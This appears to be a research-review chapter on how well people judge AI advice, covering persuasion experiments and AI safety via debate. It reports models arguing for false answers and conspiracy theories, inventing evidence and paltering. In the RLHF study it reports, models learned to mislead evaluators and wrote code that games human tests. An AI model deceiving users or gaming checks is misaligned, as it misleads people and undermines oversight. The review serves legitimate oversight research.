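Deena Weisberg and colleagues came closer to testing fluent wrong arguments in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They showed participants descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation, and asked how satisfying the explanation was. According to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, good explanations gave a mechanism and bad ones only restated the finding. Half of each kind also included neuroscience that explained nothing further.

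The 81 novices in the first study preferred good explanations to bad ones, but irrelevant neuroscience made the bad ones considerably more satisfying to them. Students taking an introductory neuroscience course responded much as the novices did. Experts did not, and they thought the neuroscience made good explanations worse.

*Idea Technology and Ideology* summarises further experiments by Weisberg's group. Participants who compared two explanations directly usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. Any reference to the brain had this effect, even without technical jargon.

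Other researchers, including Fernandez-Duque and colleagues in 2015, have replicated the effect of irrelevant neuroscience text. The evidence for a similar effect from pictures is weaker. In *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), Robert Michael and colleagues reported ten experiments in which adding a brain scan to an article made little or no difference to how persuasive readers found it. Neuroscience also seems to have less effect on some other judgments. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* describes it as having a modest effect on how much free will people attribute to someone with an addiction.

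Features other than neuroscience may have the same effect. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people also prefer explanations that are longer, cite more causes, or add an empty label for the thing explained. The minister's advisor could easily supply all three. But Weisberg's participants knew that the psychological findings were real and judged only the explanations. They accepted bad reasons for something true, much like the students who accepted bad syllogisms. Weisberg's study therefore does not show how often irrelevant neuroscience would convince someone of a false finding.

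### When good arguments win

Other experiments suggest that people are better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told university students about a proposal to require a comprehensive examination for graduation. Some students learned that it might take effect the following year, and others that it would take effect in ten years, after they had left. The students received either strong arguments for the proposal, which cited data, or weak ones, which relied on opinion and anecdote. The researchers attributed the arguments to either a national education commission or a high-school class.

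Students who might have to take the examination responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would not have to take it responded mainly to who had written them. Petty and Cacioppo built this finding into their elaboration likelihood model, in which people respond to a message's merits if they are motivated and able to think about it, and otherwise rely on cues such as the author's status.

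The minister has plenty of motivation, but this finding is less encouraging than it seems because Petty and Cacioppo usually chose their strong and weak arguments by pretesting. They counted an argument as strong if careful readers had mostly favourable thoughts about it, and as weak if those readers mostly thought of objections. The experiments therefore show that motivated readers respond to the qualities that other careful readers notice. If an argument has a flaw that careful readers generally miss, it counts as strong.

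*Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, gives a broader reason for optimism. Their argumentative theory holds that reasoning evolved mainly for producing arguments to persuade others and for evaluating other people's arguments. A bias towards his own view helps a speaker find reasons for his side, while a listener gains by accepting good arguments and rejecting bad ones, since someone whom any argument could persuade would be easy to exploit. People should therefore be lazy critics of their own arguments and better critics of other people's.

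Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested this prediction in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. Minutes later, the researchers showed them one of their own arguments as if another participant had written it. Among those who did not notice, more than half rejected the argument, and they did so more often when their original answer was wrong.

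Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier also studied how correct answers spread, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). In one of their problems, Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The correct answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her.

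The researchers gave individual participants an argument against their chosen answer, without indicating how confident its author was. On this kind of problem, many participants who had been wrong switched to the correct answer, while hardly any who had been right switched to a wrong one. In groups, arguments also explained more of the success than confidence did.

Discussion can produce correct answers that nobody began with. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) used the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards they must turn over to test a rule about what is on the two sides. About 9 percent of individuals solved it alone, compared with about 75 percent of groups of five or six. If each member had a 9 percent chance of solving it alone, only about 38 to 43 percent of such groups would have included anyone who could, so the members of many groups must have worked out the answer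 together.

### What separates good judging from bad

Anyone who hears the correct argument for the Paul and Linda problem can check all of it in a few seconds, which is not true of most advice. In *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (1986), Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis called this property demonstrability and listed its conditions. The group must share a system for deciding what is correct and have enough information to solve the problem. The member with the right answer must be able and willing to explain it, and the others must know enough to recognise it as right when they hear it.

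When all of this holds, one correct member can usually convince the rest. On general-knowledge questions, a correct member typically needs at least one other member who agrees. On questions of judgment or taste, groups mostly follow the majority. The claim that the domestic chip industry is four years behind is closer to a general-knowledge question than to a puzzle, and perhaps no one in the minister's group knows the answer.

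Demonstrability also helps explain why motivation improves judgment in some experiments but not others. Students facing an examination could read the arguments more carefully and notice that an anecdote proved little. Paying people to judge an isolated statement accurately does not help much when they have already read it once, because it contains nothing more to examine. Similarly, extra effort could help the minister find a bad inference in the treaty recommendation, but not a wrong trade figure.

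Expertise matters because it changes what a judge can check. The experts in Weisberg's study could see that the neuroscience added nothing to the explanations, but the novices could not. A little knowledge was apparently not enough, since students who had taken a neuroscience course were still misled. Belief bias shows that being able to check an argument is not enough either. Everything needed to evaluate a syllogism is on the page, yet most students still accepted invalid ones whose conclusions they believed.

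The experiments in which good arguments won also compared them with bad arguments that were rather easy to reject. Petty and Cacioppo's weak arguments looked weak to careful readers, and the wrong answers in Trouche's puzzles had short, natural defences. Nobody searched many possible defences of a wrong answer for the one readers found hardest to refute, which a capable AI advisor could do.

### Courts that judge the method

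Courts regularly face the minister's problem when they assess expert evidence they could not have produced. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and a reanalysis of published data on human patients. The lower courts rejected this evidence because its methods were not generally accepted among scientists.

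The US Supreme Court held that federal law required a different test. Before admitting scientific testimony, a trial judge should consider whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether it has passed peer review, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control how experts apply it, and whether it is generally accepted. The judge had to focus "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate." Chief Justice Rehnquist objected in a partial dissent that this would require judges to become amateur scientists.

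Four years later, in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court acknowledged that method and conclusion are not entirely distinct. An electrician with lung cancer blamed his exposure to PCBs, chemicals once common in electrical equipment. His experts cited studies in which infant mice developed tumours after being injected with massive doses. Animal experiments are a respectable method, but the mice had a different cancer and far greater exposure. The Court said that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. A judge who follows *Joiner* has to assess whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which takes more knowledge of the science than checking whether the expert used a recognised method.

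Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested whether judges have that knowledge in *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (2000). They asked 144 Florida circuit court judges whether they would admit an expert's testimony in a sexual harassment case. The judges read different descriptions of the study behind the testimony. The study was either well designed or lacked a control group, contained a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or allowed the experimenter's expectations to influence participants. The researchers also varied whether the study had been peer reviewed. Neither the flaws nor the peer review reliably affected whether the judges would admit the testimony.

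These were experienced judges whose job was to evaluate evidence, but they were working alone from a written summary. In a real case, the opposing lawyers would have good reason to find the missing control group and point it out. Lora Levett and Kovera tested a similar check with mock jurors in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008). When a second expert criticised the first one's study, the jurors trusted the first expert less, whether or not the study was flawed.

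## How easily does a single AI advisor convince people of something false?

Most people who consult an AI system read one answer from one model, and nobody argues the other side. Researchers have tested people in this position by having a language model argue for something false and recording how many accept it. The model can respond to each reader's doubts, unlike the fixed texts in most psychological experiments on argument.

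### A quiz with a persuader

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question online quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some questions were trivia, and others asked for forecasts. The researchers paid for correct answers and forbade web searches. One group of 180 worked alone. The others chatted during the quiz with either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

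For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful."

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. The paid humans moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. In a follow-up study with partly different questions, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points and lowered it by 17.5.

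| Persuader | Accuracy of people working alone | Accuracy when persuader argued for right answer | Accuracy when persuader argued for wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

The models may have done more harm than good partly because people would have answered most questions correctly without them. In the first study, people working alone got about 30 percent of the questions wrong, so an honest persuader could correct only those answers, while a deceptive one could spoil the other 70 percent. Claude corrected about 41 percent of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22 percent of those that would have been right. The higher rate of correction could mean that true answers are easier to argue for, but it could also be that many of the people who would have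 answered wrongly were guessing, and guesses are easy to change.

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, but a quiz taker's agreement with it was weaker evidence that it was right. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 82.4 percent of the time when it was right and 44.9 percent of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio was 2.1 for human persuaders. People working alone chose right answers over wrong ones by 2.4 to 1. Any protection quiz takers had against false answers seems to have come from what they already knew, and Claude's arguments weakened it.

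Claude's influence declined during the quiz. On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about one point with each later question. The decline was mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. When it argued for the right one, quiz takers followed it about as often at the end as at the beginning. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, while the human persuaders lost no influence.

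Quiz takers may have learned to distrust the models after catching them arguing for wrong answers. In some episodes, Claude argued for a wrong answer while the quiz taker stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right one. Quiz takers followed Claude 72.6 percent of the time before such an episode and 60.5 percent of the time afterwards. The same exploratory analysis found no similar drop for human persuaders. People could only catch Claude this way on questions they already knew the answer to. The minister might also test her advisor on subjects she knows well, but she would still have to guess whether an advisor that is honest about those subjects is also right about chips.

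Claude wrote about 70 words on each question, compared with 14 from the human persuaders, and used more words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". These words statistically accounted for part of its persuasive advantage over humans. But DeepSeek used them even more often and was less persuasive than Claude, so they can't be the whole explanation.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

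A quiz taker who half remembers the answer can check a bad argument against that memory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied people with less knowledge to rely on. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated how likely the theory was to be true from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. Each participant then discussed the theory with a language model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated it again.

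An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true, so a model arguing for one was almost always arguing for something false. In three of the four studies, the researchers also allowed the models to invent evidence.

The first study used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. The model raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was small enough to be chance. The second study used ordinary GPT-4o and found similar results. The safeguards made little difference because the model followed the instruction to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations.

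One participant in the second study thought there was a 49 percent chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o endorsed the idea and supplied fabricated evidence, the participant put the chance at 99 percent.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
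|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The newer models in the fourth study changed people's beliefs more. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat better at promoting the theories and Gemini 3 Pro at undermining them. Costello and colleagues concluded that there was no consistent truth advantage. Someone talking to ordinary GPT-4o was therefore about as likely to be persuaded by a false case as by a true one. A reader in that position should ignore the argument and keep her prior, but the participants changed their beliefs.

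People also tended to prefer the model that misled them. In the first study, people who heard the case for the theory rated the model 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, while those who heard the case against it gave 5.14. Those who heard the case for it also rated the model's arguments stronger and its manner more collaborative, thought it no more biased, and came to trust AI more than the other group did. The second study produced similar ratings, but the paper's pooled analysis of all four studies reports the opposite pattern, with no explanation.

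Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the model that argued against a theory was also contradicting them, which may explain much of the difference in ratings. But ordinary users of AI advice usually have some opinion of their own too. If the minister is inclined to sign, an advisor that recommends signing will probably seem more helpful to her than one that doesn't.

### Large changes and corrections

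Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth, a difference that is not visible in the averages. In the first study, 16 percent of participants who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Part of the gap may be due to the scale, because participants started at 55 on average and had slightly further to fall than to rise. The researchers also noticed the difference only after seeing the data, although it appeared again in the fourth study.

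Corrections worked well. When participants had heard the case for a theory, the researchers told them after the experiment that the AI might have used false information. A second model then rebutted each false claim in the conversation. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had become almost certain about the chemicals ended at 10. In the fourth study, people who had heard the case against their theory received the same kind of correction, and their belief stayed low, so the corrections did not simply return everyone to their starting belief.

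These were close to the best possible conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, from a model that had the whole transcript and knew the first model's instructions, and it concerned claims that a fact-checker could look up. If the minister's advisor is wrong about how far the domestic industry will lag in ten years, nobody can give her such a correction before she signs.

Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth study, they wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When models argued against a theory, the share of participants who would publicly support it fell by about 24 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for one, that share rose by less than 9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, even though both models had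 raised private belief by more than 20 points on the belief scale. A minister who must defend the treaty in parliament may be similarly cautious, at least about claims that her opponents can check.

### True statements for a false conclusion

In the third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, little more than a third of the earlier effect.

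The instruction worked partly because, in about 15 percent of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as it had been told to. In many of those, it ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in such conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by nearly 8 points, 64 percent of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had achieved.

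An advisor can mislead people with statements that are mostly true. In the second study, where the model was free to lie, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation. The study calls this paltering, which means using true facts without their context to suggest a false conclusion. Similarly, among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims about half as often as Gemini 3 Pro when promoting a theory, but raised belief more. An advisor that left out the treaty's annex on early withdrawal would also be paltering.

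GPT-5.2, the remaining model in the fourth study, mostly refused to mislead. It had the same permission to invent evidence as the others, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21 percent of conversations and argued against it in 62.5 percent. Participants it was told to persuade ended up believing the theory 14 points less than before. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of instruction, but as of early 2026 most had not. However, this resistance depends on the model being able to tell that the position is false. That is feasible for theories about the Moon landing, which many people have investigated, but much harder for a forecast about an industry.

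### Misleading without instructions

In all of these experiments, somebody told the model which side to take. An earlier study tested whether models would learn to mislead people if developers rewarded them for answers that people approve of. Developers routinely train models this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People would take too long to rate every answer during training, so developers usually train a second model to imitate human ratings and use its scores as the reward.

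Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version on ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences from a public chatbot site. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and the researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests available because they had observed that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests.

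Forty-five people then evaluated answers from before and after training. Some were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and the others were computer science and engineering students who could program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which model had produced each answer.

Training made people approve the models' answers more often, by 6 to 9 points in reading and 14 points in programming, but barely improved the answers. In every case, people accepted a much larger share of the wrong answers after training.

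| Task and reward | False acceptance rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these set-ups, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing at random between the two answers. They were not making less effort, since they used the full time allowed in the reading task and spent slightly longer than before on the programs. When the researchers instead rewarded models for actually correct answers, the models did improve at the tasks, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

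Both the untrained and the trained reading model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. When asked about the effects of moving money to open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up figures, and an evaluator agreed because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct." It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to favour the wrong answer, which could mislead even people who checked the passage. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained model defended the same answer throughout and made errors about cause and effect that were harder to notice.

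In programming, the trained model learned to get past the checks that people make. Its faulty programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but it often failed the first test an evaluator tried. The trained model's code also contained fewer of the errors that programmers look for first, and it was more tangled, so people found it harder to follow and relied more on testing.

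Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the errors with a detector that examines a model's internal activity. A similar detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but this approach did little better than chance on models that had learned to mislead through ordinary training.

This study is old and used very small models. Its evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, so they could not have read all of it. More time would probably have lowered the false acceptance rate. But the experiment supports the prediction, from the calculation about selecting among 16 drafts, that an advisor that learns from a judge's approval can become more convincing when it is wrong without being right more often, even if nobody intends this.

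### Help with checking, and suspicion

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2023) had 80 crowdworkers judge claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations of whether each claim was true. Those who read the explanations worked considerably faster than those who used the search engine and were about as accurate. But when an explanation was wrong, they relied on it too much. As in the quiz, average accuracy was acceptable even though the model helped on some questions and hurt on others.

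The researchers then had the model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This made people rely less on wrong explanations, but they were still not significantly more accurate than people using the search engine. Asking her advisor for the case against signing might therefore make the minister less likely to accept a wrong explanation, but it would not replace reading the trade data herself where she can.

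Suspicion may also protect people. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2026) report that people judge arguments more critically when they know or suspect that an AI is involved. In the experiment, described in their 2025 preprint, they turned written debates involving language models into recordings with similar voices on both sides. Listeners who did not know an AI was involved said they had changed their position 62 percent of the time, compared with about 34 percent for those who knew that at least one side was an AI, whether or not they knew which side.

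Each group had only five listeners, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The debates were also about matters of opinion, such as whether cats are better than dogs, so nobody can say whether the more critical listeners judged better. Suspicion would not help listeners if it made them equally reluctant to accept true and false arguments.

Costello and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, both towards the truth and away from it. People who used AI often were harder to persuade in both directions. Every participant in those studies knew they were talking to an AI, and the models still changed their beliefs by ten or twenty points.

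### Do these experiments exaggerate?

Critics doubt that results like these translate into much influence outside the laboratory. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that models can persuade people. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he points out that the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to use a chatbot. Outside such experiments, he argues, getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

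The cost of political campaigning illustrates Simon's point. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Generating the text costs very little, so most of the expense is in reaching people. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) also raise the possibility that language models will add little, since advertisers, campaigners and governments have long been refining their methods of persuasion.

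The argument about attention applies well to unwanted messages, but only weakly to someone who has asked for advice. The minister opened the conversation herself and will read the answer because she needs it, so no campaign has to pay to reach her. Jones and Bergen also note that people who come to treat models as assistants or colleagues may trust them, seek their advice and defer to them.

The point about existing views applies more widely. De Wynter and Yuan also had people debate a model themselves, preferably on subjects they felt strongly about. Only 3 percent said they had changed their minds after debating ChatGPT, and 11 percent after debating a version with added rules for arguing. Costello and colleagues excluded people with firm views, so their results do not show that a chatbot could persuade a committed sceptic. But people often ask for advice because they have not made up their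 minds, which makes them more like Costello's participants. A minister who had already promised voters the treaty would be harder to sway.

Paid participants also have less reason to be careful than the minister does. The median conversation about a conspiracy theory lasted between five and six minutes in the first three studies and just under ten in the fourth, and participants had little at stake. Liu and colleagues did pay quiz takers for accuracy, but they acknowledge that changing one's mind about a quiz question has almost no social consequences. The minister has a month, a staff and a reputation to protect. Unlike the quiz takers, she can look things up, and she can ask people who disagree. These advantages should help her more with claims that somebody can check than with the forecasts on which the recommendation depends.

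Finally, the experiments measure how often people accept false advice, not how often a real advisor would give it. In the quiz, Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so people who talked to it averaged about 69 percent accuracy, slightly below the 70 percent of those who worked alone. If Claude had been equally persuasive however often it was right, its advice would have raised scores if it had argued for the right answer more than about 55 percent of the time. For DeepSeek, the threshold was about 68 percent. An advisor like Claude that was right nine times in ten would have brought quiz takers to about 80 percent. A developer can measure how often an advisor is right on questions with known answers and tell its users, but the minister has no such figure for recommendations about treaties.

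## Do people judge better when two AI systems argue opposite sides?

A person who questions a single AI advisor has to find the flaws in its argument without help. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving this job to a second AI system of equal ability. They hoped that if a human judge rewarded whichever system argued more truthfully, developers could train AI systems to be honest about questions the judge could not answer on her own.

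### The debate game

In the simplest version, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a set limit. A judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. Only one agent can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The debates are used for training, and afterwards a user can ask a question and take the answer without running a debate.

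Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's reply would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason. The debate should therefore end when one agent has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind, which may be well after the judge first feels sure.

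The judge sees a single line of disagreement rather than a full list of considerations, and each agent steers it towards the other's weakest claim. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot tell whether a champion's opening move is good, but she can count the score at the end of a game between two champions. The result is some evidence about the opening, because the loser had a strong incentive to look for a better reply.

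Debate can reduce some very large questions to small ones. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and Bob says she is wrong. She must then split her total into a count for the lower half of the range and a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. They keep halving the disputed range, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

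Irving and colleagues generalised this result using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources computers need to solve them. A judge who can make only quick checks can verify a single advisor's answers to problems in NP. If two agents debate perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes all of NP and probably much more. The theorem assumes the judge makes no mistakes in her one small check. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and leave the question of whether debate works with people to experiments.

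Their proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to make her story fit everything her opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one point where it does not fit. If the claim is right, adding an opponent greatly lowers the judge's chance of accepting a false conclusion, with a much smaller drop in her chance of accepting a true one. Jan Leike and colleagues asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) whether the claim holds for statements that nobody can easily check, and whether people can judge debaters who are much better at persuasion and deception than they are.

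Irving and colleagues first tested debate without people. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and one of them had to argue for a wrong digit that it named in advance. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the programs took turns revealing. It recognised 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels, but sided with the honest program 88.9 percent of the time when the programs chose the pixels. Neither program could lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues thought debate needed some evidence of this kind, since debating how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

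They also worried that a judge might hold on to a false belief no matter what the honest agent said. If so, they suggested, a majority vote of several judges might do better than one, or developers could give more weight to the better judges.

In the original game, the agents choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters instead usually assign one side the true answer and the other a false one, to test whether the side with the true answer tends to win. If it does, agents trained to win should learn to be honest.

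### The first experiments with people

The earliest studies found no benefit. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two experiments in which people argued for opposite answers to hard questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts. One experiment used a single argument from each side, and the other used two-turn debates. According to Carro and colleagues, both showed that short debates without full access to the information do not make judges more accurate.

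Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges had to rely on what debaters told them about a text that only the debaters could see. When people did the arguing, judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy with one advisor. The researchers estimated the best possible score at about 92.5 percent. The two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them, but across all judges, verdicts given with at least 95 percent confidence were right only 88 percent of the time.

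Debate had no advantage when language models did the arguing. Judges were right 78 percent of the time after debates and 80 percent after consultancies. Dishonest human consultants often deceived the judges, but the 2023 models argued badly for wrong answers, so an opposing debater had less deception to expose.

### Hidden stories and verified quotations

By the following year, models argued better. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question came with two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Judges could not read the story, but the debaters could quote it, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. The researchers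 told judges to trust only the marked quotations.

GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each debater's argument, and a second copy of the model, which had not read the story, picked the draft most likely to persuade the judge. Consultants used the same method.

The judges were 21 people the researchers had trained and then chosen for their clear explanations and agreement with one another. They made 953 judgements about 47 questions and were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time. The researchers measured this baseline separately, on 24 questions, so debate's 28-point gain over it is approximate.

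Judges who could question the debaters between rounds were no more accurate than judges who only read the finished debate, even though the first group could ask about whatever they were unsure of.

Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a judge had chosen wrongly. In 74 percent of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. A judge who asked for contrary passages and got none could not tell whether the consultant was hiding them or none existed. In debates, the opponent could supply those passages. The most common problem in failed debates was that the honest debater had quoted the wrong passages, which happened in 67 percent of them.

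Much of the judges' accuracy probably came from the quotations. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81 percent said they mostly relied on them. Khan and colleagues also removed parts of the debate in tests with a model as judge. Accuracy was lowest when the judge saw arguments without quotations and highest when it saw quotations without arguments, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct. The minister would face this problem with any forecast about the chip industry.

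### Stronger debaters and stronger consultants

Khan and colleagues also tested whether debate works better or worse as the debaters become more persuasive. They wanted to measure persuasiveness without an answer key, since nobody will have one for the questions on which debate is most needed, so they borrowed the Elo rating from chess. They entered 20 debaters in a tournament, built from four language models with different amounts of draft selection and revision, and GPT-4-Turbo judged it. Each pair debated the same questions twice, swapping sides, so that neither gained from having the easier answers. The ratings E₁ and E₂ are the numbers that best fit the results under this formula:

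chance that debater 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A debater's expected win rate depends only on the difference between the two debaters' ratings. A debater with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts rated 141 points above Claude 2.1 with a single draft, so it should win about 69 percent of their debates.

The researchers then used the answer key to give each debater one rating for arguing the true side and another for the false side. The gap between the two is the debater's truth advantage. Debaters were generally more persuasive on the true side, and those with higher overall ratings had larger truth advantages. When copies of the same model debated each other on new questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive models.

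Stronger consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate. As they selected from more drafts, those arguing for wrong answers improved more than those arguing for right ones. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a convincing argument is weaker evidence when the advisor has picked it from 16 drafts. In a debate, the honest side also picks from 16 drafts, and in these experiments it gained more than the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues suggest that consultants arguing for wrong answers had more room to improve because developers had already trained these models to defend true answers well and false ones poorly.

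These comparisons relied on model judges, which were less accurate than people. GPT-4-Turbo was right 76 percent of the time after debates, 54 percent after consultancies and 48 percent unaided. Besides the strongest debater, people judged only two weaker ones. They were less accurate with both, as expected from the model judges' ratings. But they were about equally accurate with the two, although the model judges had rated one about 140 points above the other, so people and models may find different things persuasive. The debaters also tended towards honesty, and researchers have since begun using reinforcement learning to train debaters to win.

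### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have views, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. They took 121 claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature, and recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one that a claim was true and the other that it was false. Both could cite reference sources, and the judge could question them. The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge heard from a single copy. Judges gave an answer before and after each session.

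| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Mainstream judges finished 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Sceptics finished 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups began with similar accuracy, so knowing the scientific consensus about the disease did little to help them judge specific claims, such as how well cloth masks block the virus compared with surgical ones.

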